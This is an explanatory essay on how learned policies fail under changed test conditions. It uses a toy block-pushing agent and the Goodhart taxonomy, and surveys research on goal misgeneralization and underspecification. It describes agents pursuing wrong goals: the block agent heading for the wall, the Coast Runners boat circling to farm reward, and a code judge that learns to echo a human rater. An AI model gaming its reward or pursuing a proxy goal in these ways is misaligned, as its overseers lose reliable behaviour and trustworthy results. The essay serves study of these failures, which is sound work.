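# Regime change and extremal extrapolation: two ways a learned policy fails when test conditions change

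## The block-pushing example and the ideas it needs

A policy is the rule a trained agent uses to choose its actions. Distributional regime change and extremal extrapolation are two ways a policy that succeeds in training can fail afterwards. In distributional regime change, someone rearranges the task, for instance by moving the goal, and the strategy the agent learned stops earning reward. In extremal extrapolation, a quantity such as board size goes beyond the range the agent met in training. The names come from writing on Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes the law as what happens when people optimise a metric so hard that further optimisation stops helping or does harm.

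The example that presents both failures together is short and informal. On 18 June 2020, according to *Bounties (closed)*, LessWrong's index of such offers, a user of the discussion forum called Gurkenglas offered 100 dollars for answers to the question of what useful work a member of the public could take on. One reply proposed research to find a clear way of telling which Goodhart failure is occurring in a toy world with simple optimisers and, as a bonus, to look at which types of agent show which failures.

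In the toy world, an agent has to push blocks to a goal on a board, and its score depends on distance from the goal. In training the goal is against the right-hand wall, so an agent that has learned only to push blocks to the right does perfectly well. When the goal is somewhere else in a test, the agent still pushes blocks to the right. The writer called this a "change in regime" failure.

In the next case, called "extremal Goodhart", the agent trains on a 10x10 board and is tested on a 20x20 one, where it stops pushing once it has moved the block ten squares. In a third case, "causal Goodhart", the goal itself can move, and the agent accidentally pushes it away from the spot it is moving the blocks towards. The agent's own pushing causes this failure, which doesn't depend on a difference between training and test, so it is a separate problem from the other two.

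This sketch leaves out many details, including where the goal is on the larger board. The natural reading is that it stays at the right wall, because otherwise two things would change at once. The figure of ten squares is one more than a block can travel on a ten-wide board, which may be why the example works. An agent with a ten-square limit in its strategy would always run into the wall before it reached the limit, so no amount of training on that board would expose it.

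In a one-row version of the board, with columns numbered from the left, the score is minus the distance in squares from the block to the goal when time runs out. The block starts in column 3. In training the goal is in column 10, and the agent pushes the block there and scores 0. When the goal is moved to column 2, the agent still pushes the block to column 10 and scores −8, though leaving the block alone would have scored −1. On the 20-wide board, with the goal in column 20, the agent pushes the block from column 3 to column 13, then stops pushing and scores −7. The agent behaves very differently in the two tests, but a researcher who saw only the scores of −8 and −7 could not tell which failure produced which.

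### How the agent learns

Agents of this kind are trained by reinforcement learning. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the process to a child learning to ride a bicycle, who is given no model of balance and friction and learns by trying things, falling and adjusting. The agent is the learner, and the environment is everything it interacts with, which here is the board with its walls, block and goal. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment and takes an action, such as moving one square to the right. The environment then returns a new state and a reward, a number measuring how good the immediate result is.

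A policy assigns a probability to each possible action in each state. It is usually a neural network, and its actions are close to random at the start of training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates training with a thermostat that has to hold a room at 70°F. The reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first the thermostat switches the heater on and off regardless of the temperature. Over many episodes, the policy learns to heat the room when it is cold and not when it is warm, because this brings in more reward.

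An episode is one run of the task. In the block world, it is one board from the first move until time runs out. The return is the total reward over an episode, and training adjusts the policy to maximise the expected return. With the block-world scoring described above, the reward is zero at every step except the last, when it is minus the remaining distance. The agent therefore has to learn how earlier pushes affect the final reward, because maximising only the next reward would give it no basis for choosing between moves before the last step.

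The agent learns its policy only from episodes it has played. If two strategies earn the same return on every training board, the reward does not favor either one.

### Training and test distributions

To discuss boards the agent has not played, we need a way to describe a whole family of tasks. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses a context, which is a seed, label or list of parameters that identifies one member of the family. The context can change only between episodes. It determines where things start, what the agent can observe, how the world responds to its actions and what earns reward. Only the set of available actions stays the same across contexts. In one of the survey's examples, a policy treats hospital patients, and each patient is in effect a context.

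In the block world a context can be a pair of numbers $(n, g)$, the width of the board and the column of the goal. The training distribution gives the probability of each context during training, and the test distribution does the same for the test. A policy's expected return under either one is an average over contexts,

$$R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(c)}\left[\mathcal{R}(\pi, c)\right],$$

where $\mathcal{R}(\pi, c)$ is the return that policy $\pi$ can expect in context $c$, and $p(c)$ is the probability of that context. Training raises this average for the training distribution. What the designer cares about is the average for the test distribution, and the two can differ as much as the contexts do.

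Kirk and colleagues survey only zero-shot tests, in which the agent gets no practice on the test contexts and no data from them. The block-pushing tests also make most sense as zero-shot tests, because an agent given a few thousand episodes with the goal in its new place would presumably learn to push the block there, leaving no failure to classify.

The usual measure of the drop in performance is the generalisation gap, which is the expected return in training minus the expected return in the test. The gap is 8 for the moved goal and 7 for the enlarged board. Kirk and colleagues warn against relying on it alone, because a policy that acts at random is likely to do equally badly in training and in the test, and so have a gap of zero.

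They also point out that when the reward varies between contexts, the policy often needs some indication of the goal, because otherwise no single policy can solve every context. This is important for the first test. If the agent in the block world could not see the goal, pushing right would be sensible after training in which the goal was always on the right, and the test would be unfair because no policy could pass it except by luck. The example is interesting only if the goal is visible on every board, so that a policy that headed for it would have passed.

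### Support and scale

The support of a distribution is the set of situations that it can produce at all. When a designer picks out some contexts for training, every other context gets a training probability of exactly zero:

$$p_{\text{train}}(c) = \begin{cases} p(c)/Z & \text{if } c \text{ is in the training set} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

with $Z$ a constant that makes the remaining probabilities add up to one. In the block world as the reply sketched it, the support contains a single context, $(10, 10)$. The moved goal, $(10, 2)$, lies outside it. So does the larger board, $(20, 20)$. Support on its own therefore does not separate the two failures.

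A context outside the support also doesn't have to be hard. Procgen is a suite of arcade-style games with program-generated levels. In its standard protocol, the agent trains on 200 levels and is then tested on the full range of levels the program can make. Nearly all of those had zero probability in training, but the 200 were a random sample from the same generator, so whatever varies in the test also varied to some extent in training. In the block-pushing example, the goal was always at the right wall during training, so the agent never saw it in the other places it could be.

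Only some of the things that vary between contexts have an order. Kirk and colleagues give game modes and visual distractions as unordered examples, and the number of objects of some type as a typical ordered one. Continuous quantities, such as friction, are all ordered. A scale variable is an ordered quantity of the task, such as board width, distance or sequence length. Only a scale variable can go beyond its training range. If the training widths stop at 10, a width of 20 is beyond the range and a width of 40 is further beyond it, but a new colour scheme can't be beyond the range because colour schemes have no order.

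Order also makes it meaningful to call one context near another. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) bases a training method on this idea. The method starts from one training context and estimates what experience in nearby contexts would look like by assuming that the rewards and the environment's dynamics change linearly with the context parameters. This assumption is reasonable where the environment changes smoothly with its parameters, but it would make little sense for a jump between game modes.

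The goal's column is also an ordered quantity, though. It was always 10 in training and is 2 in the test, so one could say the test goes outside the training range, just as a width of 20 does. With only one training context, regime change and extremal extrapolation are hard to distinguish.

They no longer coincide once training includes some variety. Suppose the agent practises on boards of every width from 5 to 15, always with the goal at the right wall. It has then seen goals in every column from 5 to 15, but never a goal away from that wall.

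| Test | Width | Goal column | Both numbers within the training range? | Goal at the right wall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal moved | 12 | 7 | Yes | No |
| Board enlarged | 20 | 20 | No | Yes |
| Both changes | 20 | 7 | No, the width is too large | No |

In the first row, each value is within the training range and only the pairing is new. Kirk and colleagues call this combinatorial interpolation, because the agent saw each factor's value in training but not the combination. The second row keeps the pairing but goes outside the training range, which they call extrapolation. A real test can easily do both, as in the last row, and then a bad score could come from either change or from the two together. Kirk and colleagues add that every form of generalisation gets harder when training ties two factors so tightly that the policy cannot learn that they vary independently. The goal and the wall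 are tied this tightly, so an agent trained this way could also fail in the second row, even though the pairing still holds there.

The arrangement of a task can also change without the goal moving. DeepMind (2017) had already described an example in a small grid environment called "lava world". The agent has to reach a green tile without stepping on red lava, which brings a negative reward and ends the episode. In training, the shortest path runs right beside the lava. In the test, the lava lake shifts into the next row and blocks that path, so an agent that has memorised its old route will walk straight into the lava. Lava world is closer to the moved goal than to the enlarged board, because a relation between parts of the task, here the lava and the old path, has changed, while the grid can stay the same size.

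### A correct reward throughout

In the block-pushing example, the reward is correct in training and in both tests, so an error in the reward can't explain why the agent pushes the block away from its goal. The score measures the block's distance from the goal, wherever the goal is and however large the board is. When the agent pushes the block to the far wall, its score of −8 correctly reflects the bad result.

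Suppose instead that the reward had been incorrect because the designer, having noticed that the goal was always on the right, rewarded the agent for the number of squares it moved the block rightward. The agent could have behaved exactly the same way in training. But in the test with the moved goal, it would have received a high score for pushing the block the wrong way, and a designer who looked only at scores would not have noticed the error.

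That rightward score would be a proxy, a measure that agrees with the intended goal in training but can differ from it in other conditions. Most discussion of Goodhart's law concerns proxies like this, which people choose and then optimise. LessWrong's *Goodhart's Law* gives the usual explanation of why they fail, which is that a proxy only partly describes the real goal, and an optimiser acts on all of the proxy, including the parts nobody wanted. The block world has no such faulty measure. If there is a proxy in the first test, it is in what the agent has learned, with "the right wall" standing in for "the goal". Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when an agent trained on a correct reward competently pursues a wrong aim like this.

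The agent that stops pushing after ten squares is harder to describe. It may have learned the aim "move the block ten squares", in which case it achieved its aim, but the aim was wrong. Or it may have been aiming for the goal, using a method that stops working after ten squares. On the 20x20 board, it left the block in column 13 with the goal visible, which fits both accounts.

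## What "regime change" and "extremal" mean in the Goodhart taxonomy

The two names in the block-pushing example come from a classification in which regime change was one type of extremal failure. The classification builds on a 1975 remark by the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down when someone tries to use it for control. Keith Hoskin later reformulated the remark, and Marilyn Strathern popularised it, as the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*).

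Scott Garrabrant proposed that Goodhart's law has at least four mechanisms. Suppose a coach wants good basketball players but can see only how tall they are. In regressional Goodhart, selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for its error. Height helps, but a random seven-footer is probably not as good as the best player in the league. In causal Goodhart, someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't advance the goal, such as putting players in high heels. In adversarial Goodhart, other people learn which proxy is being used and exploit it, as when hopeful players lie about their height.

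In extremal Goodhart, very high values of the proxy occur in circumstances unlike those in which people observed its correlation with the goal. For example, height is correlated with basketball ability, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, grew to that height because of a pituitary disorder. He needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play basketball at all.

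Garrabrant also gave a mathematical example of extremal failure, in which the goal $G$ and the proxy $M$ follow a joint normal distribution with a positive correlation, restricted to points inside a large circle, $M^2 + G^2 < r^2$. We draw $k$ points and keep the one with the highest $M$. At first, increasing $k$ tends to raise both $M$ and $G$ for the chosen point. But as $k$ grows without limit, its $M$ approaches $r$, which forces its $G$ toward 0.

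For illustration, take a correlation of 0.8, a radius of 5, and variables with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Proxy value of the chosen point | Goal value the correlation predicts | Highest goal value the circle allows |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| 4.9 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 0 |

The boundary has little effect on the goal value at 3, begins to matter at about 4 and almost entirely determines the goal value at 4.9. Finding a point as far out as 4.9 would take trillions of draws, so such points barely affect the correlation across the whole sample, and measuring that correlation beforehand would have given no warning. Without the circle, the goal value would still fall short of the proxy value, which is regressional Goodhart, but it would keep rising with $k$.

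In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) relate the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. They consider extremal failures harder to anticipate because an optimiser's behaviour can change sharply as the system scales up.

### The two forms of extremal failure

Manheim and Garrabrant put this into a common notation. They call whoever does the choosing a regulator, which selects from a set of possible states $s$. Each state has a goal value $G(s)$, which the regulator can't act on directly, and a proxy value $M(s)$, which it can. The regulator keeps a state if $M(s) \geq c$ and rejects it otherwise. Raising the threshold $c$ is the simplest way to increase selection pressure, which is how strongly selection by a proxy favours states with high proxy values. They define a Goodhart effect as a case where optimisation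 causes the statistical relationship between goal and proxy to collapse.

They split extremal Goodhart into two forms. In the one they call change in regime, the proxy relates to the goal differently in different regions, and selection moves the system from one region into another:

$$G = \begin{cases} M + x & \text{where } M \leq a \\ M + y & \text{where } M > a. \end{cases}$$

Take $a = 10$, $x = 0$ and $y = -8$. The goal then equals the proxy when $M \leq 10$ and is 8 lower than the proxy when $M > 10$. A state with $M = 10$ has $G = 10$, but a state with $M = 11$ has $G = 3$, and the goal does not pass 10 again until $M$ exceeds 18. Suppose there are twelve states, one for each whole-number value of $M$ from 1 to 12. Their average goal value is about 5.2. Keeping only states with $M \geq 8$ leaves five and raises the average to 6.8. Keeping only states with $M \geq 11$ leaves two, with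 goal values of 3 and 4, and the average drops to 3.5.

In this simple model, a higher proxy is still better within each side of the boundary, and all the harm comes from crossing it. If states with $M = 30$ were available, a regulator who selected hard enough would reach $G = 22$ and do better than before. But the formula is only an illustration, and the relationship beyond a real boundary could take any form.

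Manheim and Garrabrant give two examples involving wind. In the first, the measurement is at fault. An instrument may read too low when the wind exceeds its design tolerance, so the relationship between measured speed and damage is different at the top of the scale. In the second, the physical process differs. Wind speed depends on height in one way in the lowest layer of the atmosphere and in another way above it, so a rule learned correctly near the ground fails higher up.

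The other form is model insufficiency. Here the relationship is the same everywhere, but the regulator has an approximation of it that is good only in the region where the observations were made. The formula in the paper is

$$M = G(s) + G'(s),$$

where $G'(s)$ is best read as the error that the simplification leaves behind. Suppose the true relationship is $G = s - s^2/40$ and an analyst who has seen only small values of $s$ uses $M = s$, so that the error is $s^2/40$. At $s = 2$ the goal is 1.9, and the analyst could easily overlook a difference of 0.1. The goal reaches its peak of 10 at $s = 20$, where the proxy is already twice as high. Beyond that, raising the proxy lowers the goal, and at $s = 40$ the goal is back to 0. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to underfitting in machine learning, where someone fits a low-degree polynomial because the higher-order terms are small in the observed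 region, and selection then moves to a region where those terms matter.

The two forms seem to differ in whether more precise measurement could reveal the problem. The analyst who uses $M = s$ could in principle have noticed it by measuring more precisely at $s = 2$, because the relationship is already curved there. In the regime-change example, no measurement below $M = 10$, however precise, would reveal the drop at 11. The analyst would have to observe a state on the other side of the boundary or know from another source that the boundary existed.

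But Manheim and Garrabrant do not fully separate the two forms. When a proxy also depends on a cause the regulator overlooked, they call it model insufficiency if that cause has a different distribution from the error the regulator expected, and regime change if that cause contains a nonlinearity. Yet in their account of underfitting, they put neglected squared terms, which are also nonlinear, under model insufficiency.

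Both forms require only selection, meaning that the regulator picks among states without altering them. Causal Goodhart involves an intervention. In the paper's example, someone uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, and builds so many that they change the wind and invalidate the model. Manheim, in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, regards regressional and extremal failures as mistakes of over-optimisation that designers should be able to avoid by limiting optimisation and checking before they move into new territory. Manheim expects caution to help less with causal failures, because it is hard to infer causes correctly and an action's effects are predicted with the same mistaken model that was used to choose it.

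### Objections to the taxonomy

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that one of the four types, regressional Goodhart, isn't Goodhart at all. If taller players are better on average across the whole range of heights, height is as good a guide among very tall people as among everyone else, and no regularity has collapsed. The post would reserve the name for failures beyond the error that comes with any imperfect correlation. Extremal Goodhart still qualifies by that standard. The post also objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful, and that this category refers to agents while the others refer to statistics, which makes it hard to show that the categories are exclusive and complete. Manheim agreed that the adversarial type was less clear than the others and needed more work. He later took the view that every failure involving several agents is really one of the single-agent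 failures, brought about by misaligned goals or poor coordination.

Majka and El-Mhamdi credit the taxonomy with separating cases but say that it does not fully formalise the problem. More formal work shows that regressional failures can also be severe, which complicates Garrabrant's view that regressional Goodhart is by far the most benign type. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study a proxy equal to the goal plus a discrepancy, $M = G + \xi$, which is also how Manheim and Garrabrant model the regressional case. When the discrepancy has a normal distribution, Goodhart's law is very weak. When it follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that huge errors are more common than huge successes, the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among the top values of the proxy. Selecting hard on the proxy then does damage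 even without a regime change or a mistaken extrapolation.

This literature also uses "regime" to mean a degree of severity, which has nothing to do with a goal being moved. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) uses "strong Goodhart regime" for cases where optimising the proxy further seriously harms the true goal. It argues that nobody can tell in advance whether a given learning problem is in that regime, because the true goal can't be written down mathematically.

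### How the usage diverged

The terms soon moved from economics and statistics to the behaviour of trained agents. Krakovna and Kumar (2019), in *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law*, assigned known AI safety problems to Garrabrant's types and used both extremal subtypes. Their example of regime change is a boat-racing game called Coast Runners. As DeepMind (2020) describes it, the designers wanted the boat to finish the race as quickly as possible and gave the agent extra reward for hitting green blocks along the track. The agent learned to go in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. Krakovna and Kumar explain that following the track is only a local maximum of the reward, better than similar courses but not the best one available. Hitting blocks goes along with making progress while the boat follows the track, but not in the region where the agent found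 the global maximum.

They classify side effects under model insufficiency, with a broken vase as the example. The reward doesn't depend on whether the vase is intact, so the intended behaviour earns the maximum reward, but so do many other behaviours, including ones that break the vase.

The boat fits the 2018 definition well, because the agent reached the bad region by optimising the reward and nobody had altered the game. The vase fits less well, because Manheim and Garrabrant had in mind an approximation whose error grows as selection proceeds, whereas here the reward leaves out a variable. And if the reward is equal with and without the vase, selecting for reward doesn't push the agent towards breaking the vase, but doesn't prevent it from doing so either. Krakovna and Kumar are unsure about a different part of their scheme, which is where to draw the line between regressional and extremal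 effects, since a poor choice of formalism could also lead to extremal ones.

In the block-pushing example of 2020, regime change is no longer a subtype. It stands beside extremal Goodhart as an alternative. To see how far this is from the 2018 formula, let $b$ be the column where the block ends up, and treat it as the agent's proxy, since the agent has learned to make $b$ as large as it can. In training, with the goal in column 10, the score is

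$$G = b - 10,$$

so every push to the right gains a point. With the goal in column 2, the score for a block at or to the right of the goal is

$$G = 2 - b,$$

and every push to the right loses a point. The relationship between proxy and goal has certainly changed, and has in fact reversed. But the block ends in column 10 both times. In the 2018 formula the relationship changes because $M$ passes a threshold, and here $M$ has the same value before and after. What changed is the column of the goal, which that formula does not contain. The nearest thing in the 2018 paper is probably the overlooked extra cause, something that affects the outcome but which the regulator has left out of the model. In the block world the goal's position is such a cause, and it never varied in training.

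The meaning of "extremal" has shifted too. On the 20-wide board the score is $G = b - 20$, so a push to the right still gains a point, and the agent fails because it stops in column 13. Garrabrant's extremal failures come from pursuing a proxy too far, whereas this agent doesn't go far enough, and it is the board that is extreme. Of the two forms in the 2018 paper, model insufficiency is the closer match, because "ten squares is always enough" is true on every ten-wide board and becomes a worse approximation as boards get wider. On this reading, the block example keeps roughly the old pair of subtypes but uses the name of the whole family, "extremal", for one of them.

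Separate names for the two senses of regime change help avoid confusion. "Regime change by selection" can refer to the 2018 sense, in which optimising a proxy moves the system into a region where the proxy relates differently to the goal. "Distributional regime change" can refer to the block-world sense, in which someone outside the system rearranges the task. "Model insufficiency" can keep its 2018 meaning, and "extremal extrapolation" can refer to the failure on the larger board.

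### Is the block failure a Goodhart effect?

The block-world failure does not meet Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, because optimisation has to cause the collapse, and here the tester causes it by moving the goal. The goal would still have been in column 2 during the test however gently or forcefully the agent had pushed the block in training.

Garrabrant made the same distinction when a reader objected that extrapolating beyond one's data shouldn't count as Goodhart. He agreed that a mismatch between the training data and the environment isn't always Goodhart, but said it is when the mismatch arises because the proxy is large and the proxy is large because someone is optimising it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2022) uses "extremal Goodhart" the same way, for cases where optimising against a learned reward model shifts the outputs away from the model's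 training data.

There is a case for the opposite answer, which depends on looking at a different optimiser. The agent chooses actions, but training chooses the agent's policy. One can treat each policy as a state $s$, its return in training as the proxy $M$, and its return in the test as the goal $G$. The one-row board, with the block starting in column 3, then gives these values:

| Policy | Return in training, goal in column 10 | Return in the test, goal in column 2 |
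|---|---|---|
| Leave the block alone | −7 | −1 |
| Push it to the right wall | 0 | −8 |
| Push it to the goal | 0 | 0 |

A threshold of −7 keeps all three policies, and their average return in the test is −3. A threshold of 0 removes the policy of leaving the block alone, and the average falls to −4. Selecting harder for the proxy has led to a worse result on the goal, which looks like a Goodhart effect. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's view that overfitting can count as an instance of Goodhart's law supports this description.

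However, the result depends on which policies are on the list, and adding a few more that head for the goal would reverse it. More importantly, the right and wrong policies tie at a training return of 0, much as the intact and broken vases tie, so something other than the reward must determine which one the agent learns. Calling this a Goodhart effect is defensible, but by the same reasoning almost any failure to generalise would be one.

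Mateusz defines Goodhart failure more broadly in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, a post presenting work done at the research group Convergence Analysis. Under this definition, a failure occurs whenever a change in the target falls short of expectations and we then see that we should have acted differently. The post attributes every such failure to a mistake about how actions, targets and measurements are causally related, and it treats extremal Goodhart as a special case of a mistake about the function that links them.

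The typology also separates three reasons why someone's beliefs about those relationships may be wrong. In a learning failure, they were wrong from the start. In a transfer failure, they were right when learned but became outdated, for example because the environment changed. In a non-interference failure, they would have stayed right if the agent's own action had not changed the relationships. The moved goal is a transfer failure, while the block-world agent that accidentally pushes a movable goal away suffers a non-interference failure. Unlike "regime change", these terms specify who or what changed the relationship.

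Some real cases fall in between. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) includes examples where the agent causes the shift itself. In one, an agent in a small grid world earns reward by chopping trees, and as it gets better at this, it thins out the forest that its later reward depends on. The agent's own success ends the conditions in which chopping quickly worked well, so the optimisation does cause the collapse, even though the failure otherwise resembles the one in the block world.

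### Is it a specification failure?

Krakovna and Kumar were classifying specification problems, but the block failure may not be one, because the reward was correct. The usual approach to this question distinguishes three descriptions of what a system is for. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, illustrate them with a robot that has to move a mug. The ideal specification is what the designer really wants, which is for the mug to be in its new place within a certain time, with nothing broken. The design specification is the objective the designer builds in, such as a formula that rewards keeping a distance from other objects and penalises slowness. The revealed specification is what the system turns out to do.

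In the Coast Runners game, the ideal and design specifications differ because the designers wanted the agent to finish the race but rewarded it for hitting green blocks. In the block world, those two specifications match, but the revealed specification, which is something like "get the block to the right-hand wall", differs from the design specification.

Taxonomies differ on whether a gap between the design and revealed specifications is a specification problem. The taxonomy that Krakovna and Kumar started from counts some of these gaps as specification problems, including tampering, where an agent interferes with its own reward. To classify these gaps, they added another level, the implementation specification, which is the code that runs. Tampering exploits flaws between the design and the code. If the code is right and the behaviour is still wrong, they call it a robustness problem. The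 block world's code is correct, so the failure to push the block to the moved goal would be a robustness problem.

Shah and colleagues reach the same conclusion for goal misgeneralization, which they describe as a form of robustness failure. *Outer vs inner misalignment* (Ngo, 2022) classifies competent but undesirable behavior in a new environment by the score the original reward function gives it. If the score is high, as it is for the circling boat, the reward was misspecified; if it is low, as it is for the agent that scores −8 by pushing the block to the wrong end of the row, the policy has misgeneralized its goal.

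The argument for calling it a specification failure starts from a broad definition of specification. Rudner and Toner define it as conveying to a system exactly what its designers would like it to do, though they mainly discuss the choice of objective and note that the word has other uses in machine learning. A designer who always puts the goal against the right-hand wall has arguably not conveyed that the goal matters and the wall doesn't. *Take Goodhart Seriously* treats finite training data as a second source of misspecification, alongside the objective. In a discussion under *A misalignment taxonomy*, one participant says that any failure to generalise can be construed as a failure to specify the right training. The same participant takes this as a reason to avoid that usage and to ask instead whether the objective departs from the designer's intention or the AI departs from the objective.

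That seems the better choice for the block world, because the wide usage would give the boat and the block the same diagnosis, even though the boat's designers could start by correcting the reward and the block world's designer has no reward error to correct. The wide usage still has some merit, because the scoring formula covers every possible board but the agent only receives scores from boards it has played. On those boards, the distance to the goal and the distance to the right-hand wall are equal or differ only by a constant.

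## Why training cannot separate the intended strategy from one tied to goal placement

On the ten-column, one-row board, pushing the block to the right-hand wall and pushing it to the goal both scored 0 when the block started in column 3 and the goal was in column 10. If the goal stays in column 10 in every training episode, the two strategies take the same actions in the same order from every starting column, so they earn the same reward at every step.

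More training with the goal in column 10 would not help, because the two strategies produce the same actions in every such episode.

They differ once the goal can be somewhere else. Suppose the goal is equally likely to be in any of the ten columns. Pushing to the wall leaves the block 9 squares away when the goal is in column 1, 8 squares away when it is in column 2, and so on. The average distance is

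$$\frac{9 + 8 + \dots + 1 + 0}{10} = 4.5,$$

while pushing to the goal always leaves a distance of 0.

Now suppose the designer picks a random goal column in 2% of training episodes and uses column 10 in the rest. The wall strategy then misses the goal by an average of $0.02 \times 4.5 = 0.09$ squares per episode, so the reward now favours the intended strategy, but only slightly. A policy that always headed for the goal but stopped one square short in a tenth of episodes would miss by an average of 0.1 squares, so it would score slightly worse than the wall strategy, which ignores the goal. Only about 18 episodes in 1,000 distinguish the wall strategy from the intended one, because one in ten of the random goals still lands in column 10. In those 18 episodes, however, the wall strategy misses by 5 squares on average.

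*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. It calls a training level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. Such levels never provide a training signal against pursuing the proxy. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training levels that distinguish the two, and suppose training stops at a policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If $\alpha \leq \varepsilon$, that policy could be one that pursues the proxy. In the block world $\alpha$ is 0.018. Dividing distances by 9 gives the right scale, and on that scale the wall strategy is only 0.01 short of perfect. The theorem shows that training can produce a policy that pursues the proxy, but it doesn't estimate how likely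 this is. In the paper's experiments in three grid worlds, ordinary training needed from about 1% to about 10% of levels to be distinguishing to avoid the failure.

### Underspecification

The tie between the two strategies is an example of underspecification. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on new data from the training distribution. Testing on held-out data, the usual check in machine learning, therefore can't detect underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues compare underspecification to a system of equations with more unknowns than independent equations, which has many solutions.

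The comparison works almost literally for the block world. Suppose a policy pushes the block to column $aw + bg$, where $w$ is the wall's column and $g$ is the goal's. On the ten-wide training board, a perfect score requires

$$10a + 10b = 10, \quad \text{or} \quad a + b = 1.$$

Pushing to the wall ($a = 1$, $b = 0$), pushing to the goal ($a = 0$, $b = 1$) and aiming halfway between them all satisfy this equation. Training on boards of every width from 5 to 15, with the goal still at the wall, gives $wa + wb = w$, which is the same equation again. Adding one ten-wide board with the goal in column 4 gives $10a + 4b = 4$, and the only solution to both equations is $a = 0$, $b = 1$. Variety in training helps here only if it separates the goal from the wall. One such board is enough in the algebra because the equations have to hold exactly, but a network that only has to reach a good average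 can get one board in fifty wrong.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, in which the model the designer wants would score worse in training than a flawed one. Their example of structural failure is a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on ink marks doctors drew around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the image didn't show, so the best-scoring model had to use the ink. In the block world, by contrast, the intended strategy already scores perfectly in training.

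One practical sign that a training process is underspecified is that models can behave very differently in new conditions even though they differ only in their random seed, the number that sets the random choices made in training. But this sign can be absent. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on video-game levels with the goal in a fixed place. When they moved the goal, the agents failed in the same way across several seeds. The reward in the training levels did not separate the intended strategy from one tied to the goal's placement, so something else in the learning process must have favored the same strategy each time. Agreement between seeds is therefore weak evidence that the training data determined the strategy.

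Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turn the tie into a formal result in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. A training environment is ambiguous between two objectives if, throughout training, the same policies are optimal for both. If the objectives diverge substantially elsewhere, and the training method may return any agent that is optimal in training, then the method may return one that pursues the wrong objective. In one of their examples, an AI learns to judge code using labels from a human engineer who makes no mistakes on the training snippets. "Say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" fit those labels equally well, but they give different answers on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find.

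The result depends on the assumption that the training method has no bias toward either of two agents that perform equally well. It would not apply to a method that reliably selected for the intended goal.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward an agent is maximising from its behaviour, has the same difficulty in the opposite direction. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of unidentifiability. Representational unidentifiability is mostly harmless, because doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to all of them, never changes what an optimal agent does. Experimental unidentifiability is more serious, because it involves rewards that would lead to different behaviour in some environment the observer hasn't tried.

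In Amin and Singh's example, an agent in a small maze always takes the shortest path to a square $x$. This behavior fits two explanations: only $x$ is rewarding, or another square $y$ carries a smaller reward and the agent passes through it when doing so adds no steps. If the experimenter moves the walls, the agent may turn out to prefer $y$ when $x$ is at least 11 steps away and $y$ is at most 4. In simulations on 10×10 mazes with a top reward of 10, their best estimate of the rewards from a single maze was still off by more than 5 on its worst square.

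Someone watching the block-world agent in training would have the same problem, because seven pushes to the right are consistent with both strategies. Langosco and colleagues draw this parallel. Watching for longer doesn't solve the problem. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) groups together reward functions that a given source of data cannot distinguish, even in unlimited amounts. Changing the environment can split such a group. If an experimenter could design any environment, the number of environments needed would grow only with the logarithm of the number of states.

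Even an observer who knew the agent's goal might not be able to predict its behaviour in new conditions. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical AI that has learned exactly how two treatments affect its patients. It must then treat patients who also take another drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two causal models fit everything the AI did and saw in training, yet they favour different treatments for the new patients, and an observer can't know which model the AI has learned. The paper also derives bounds that let an observer rule out some decisions in other cases, so behaviour in training is informative but often not decisive.

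### Two necessary conditions

Langosco and colleagues suggest two conditions for an agent to pursue a wrong goal competently after training. The training environment must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills. A proxy must also be correlated with the intended goal in training but not in the test.

Without enough variety in training, an agent tends to memorise a sequence of actions. If the block always started in column 3, "push right seven times" would score perfectly, but from column 1 it would leave the block in column 8, which is neither the wall nor the goal. Varying the starting column eliminates that strategy but leaves the other two with equal scores. The proxy is necessary because the agent did well in training, so any goal it appears to pursue must have coincided with the intended one there. If the two still coincided in the test, the agent would do well in the test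 too.

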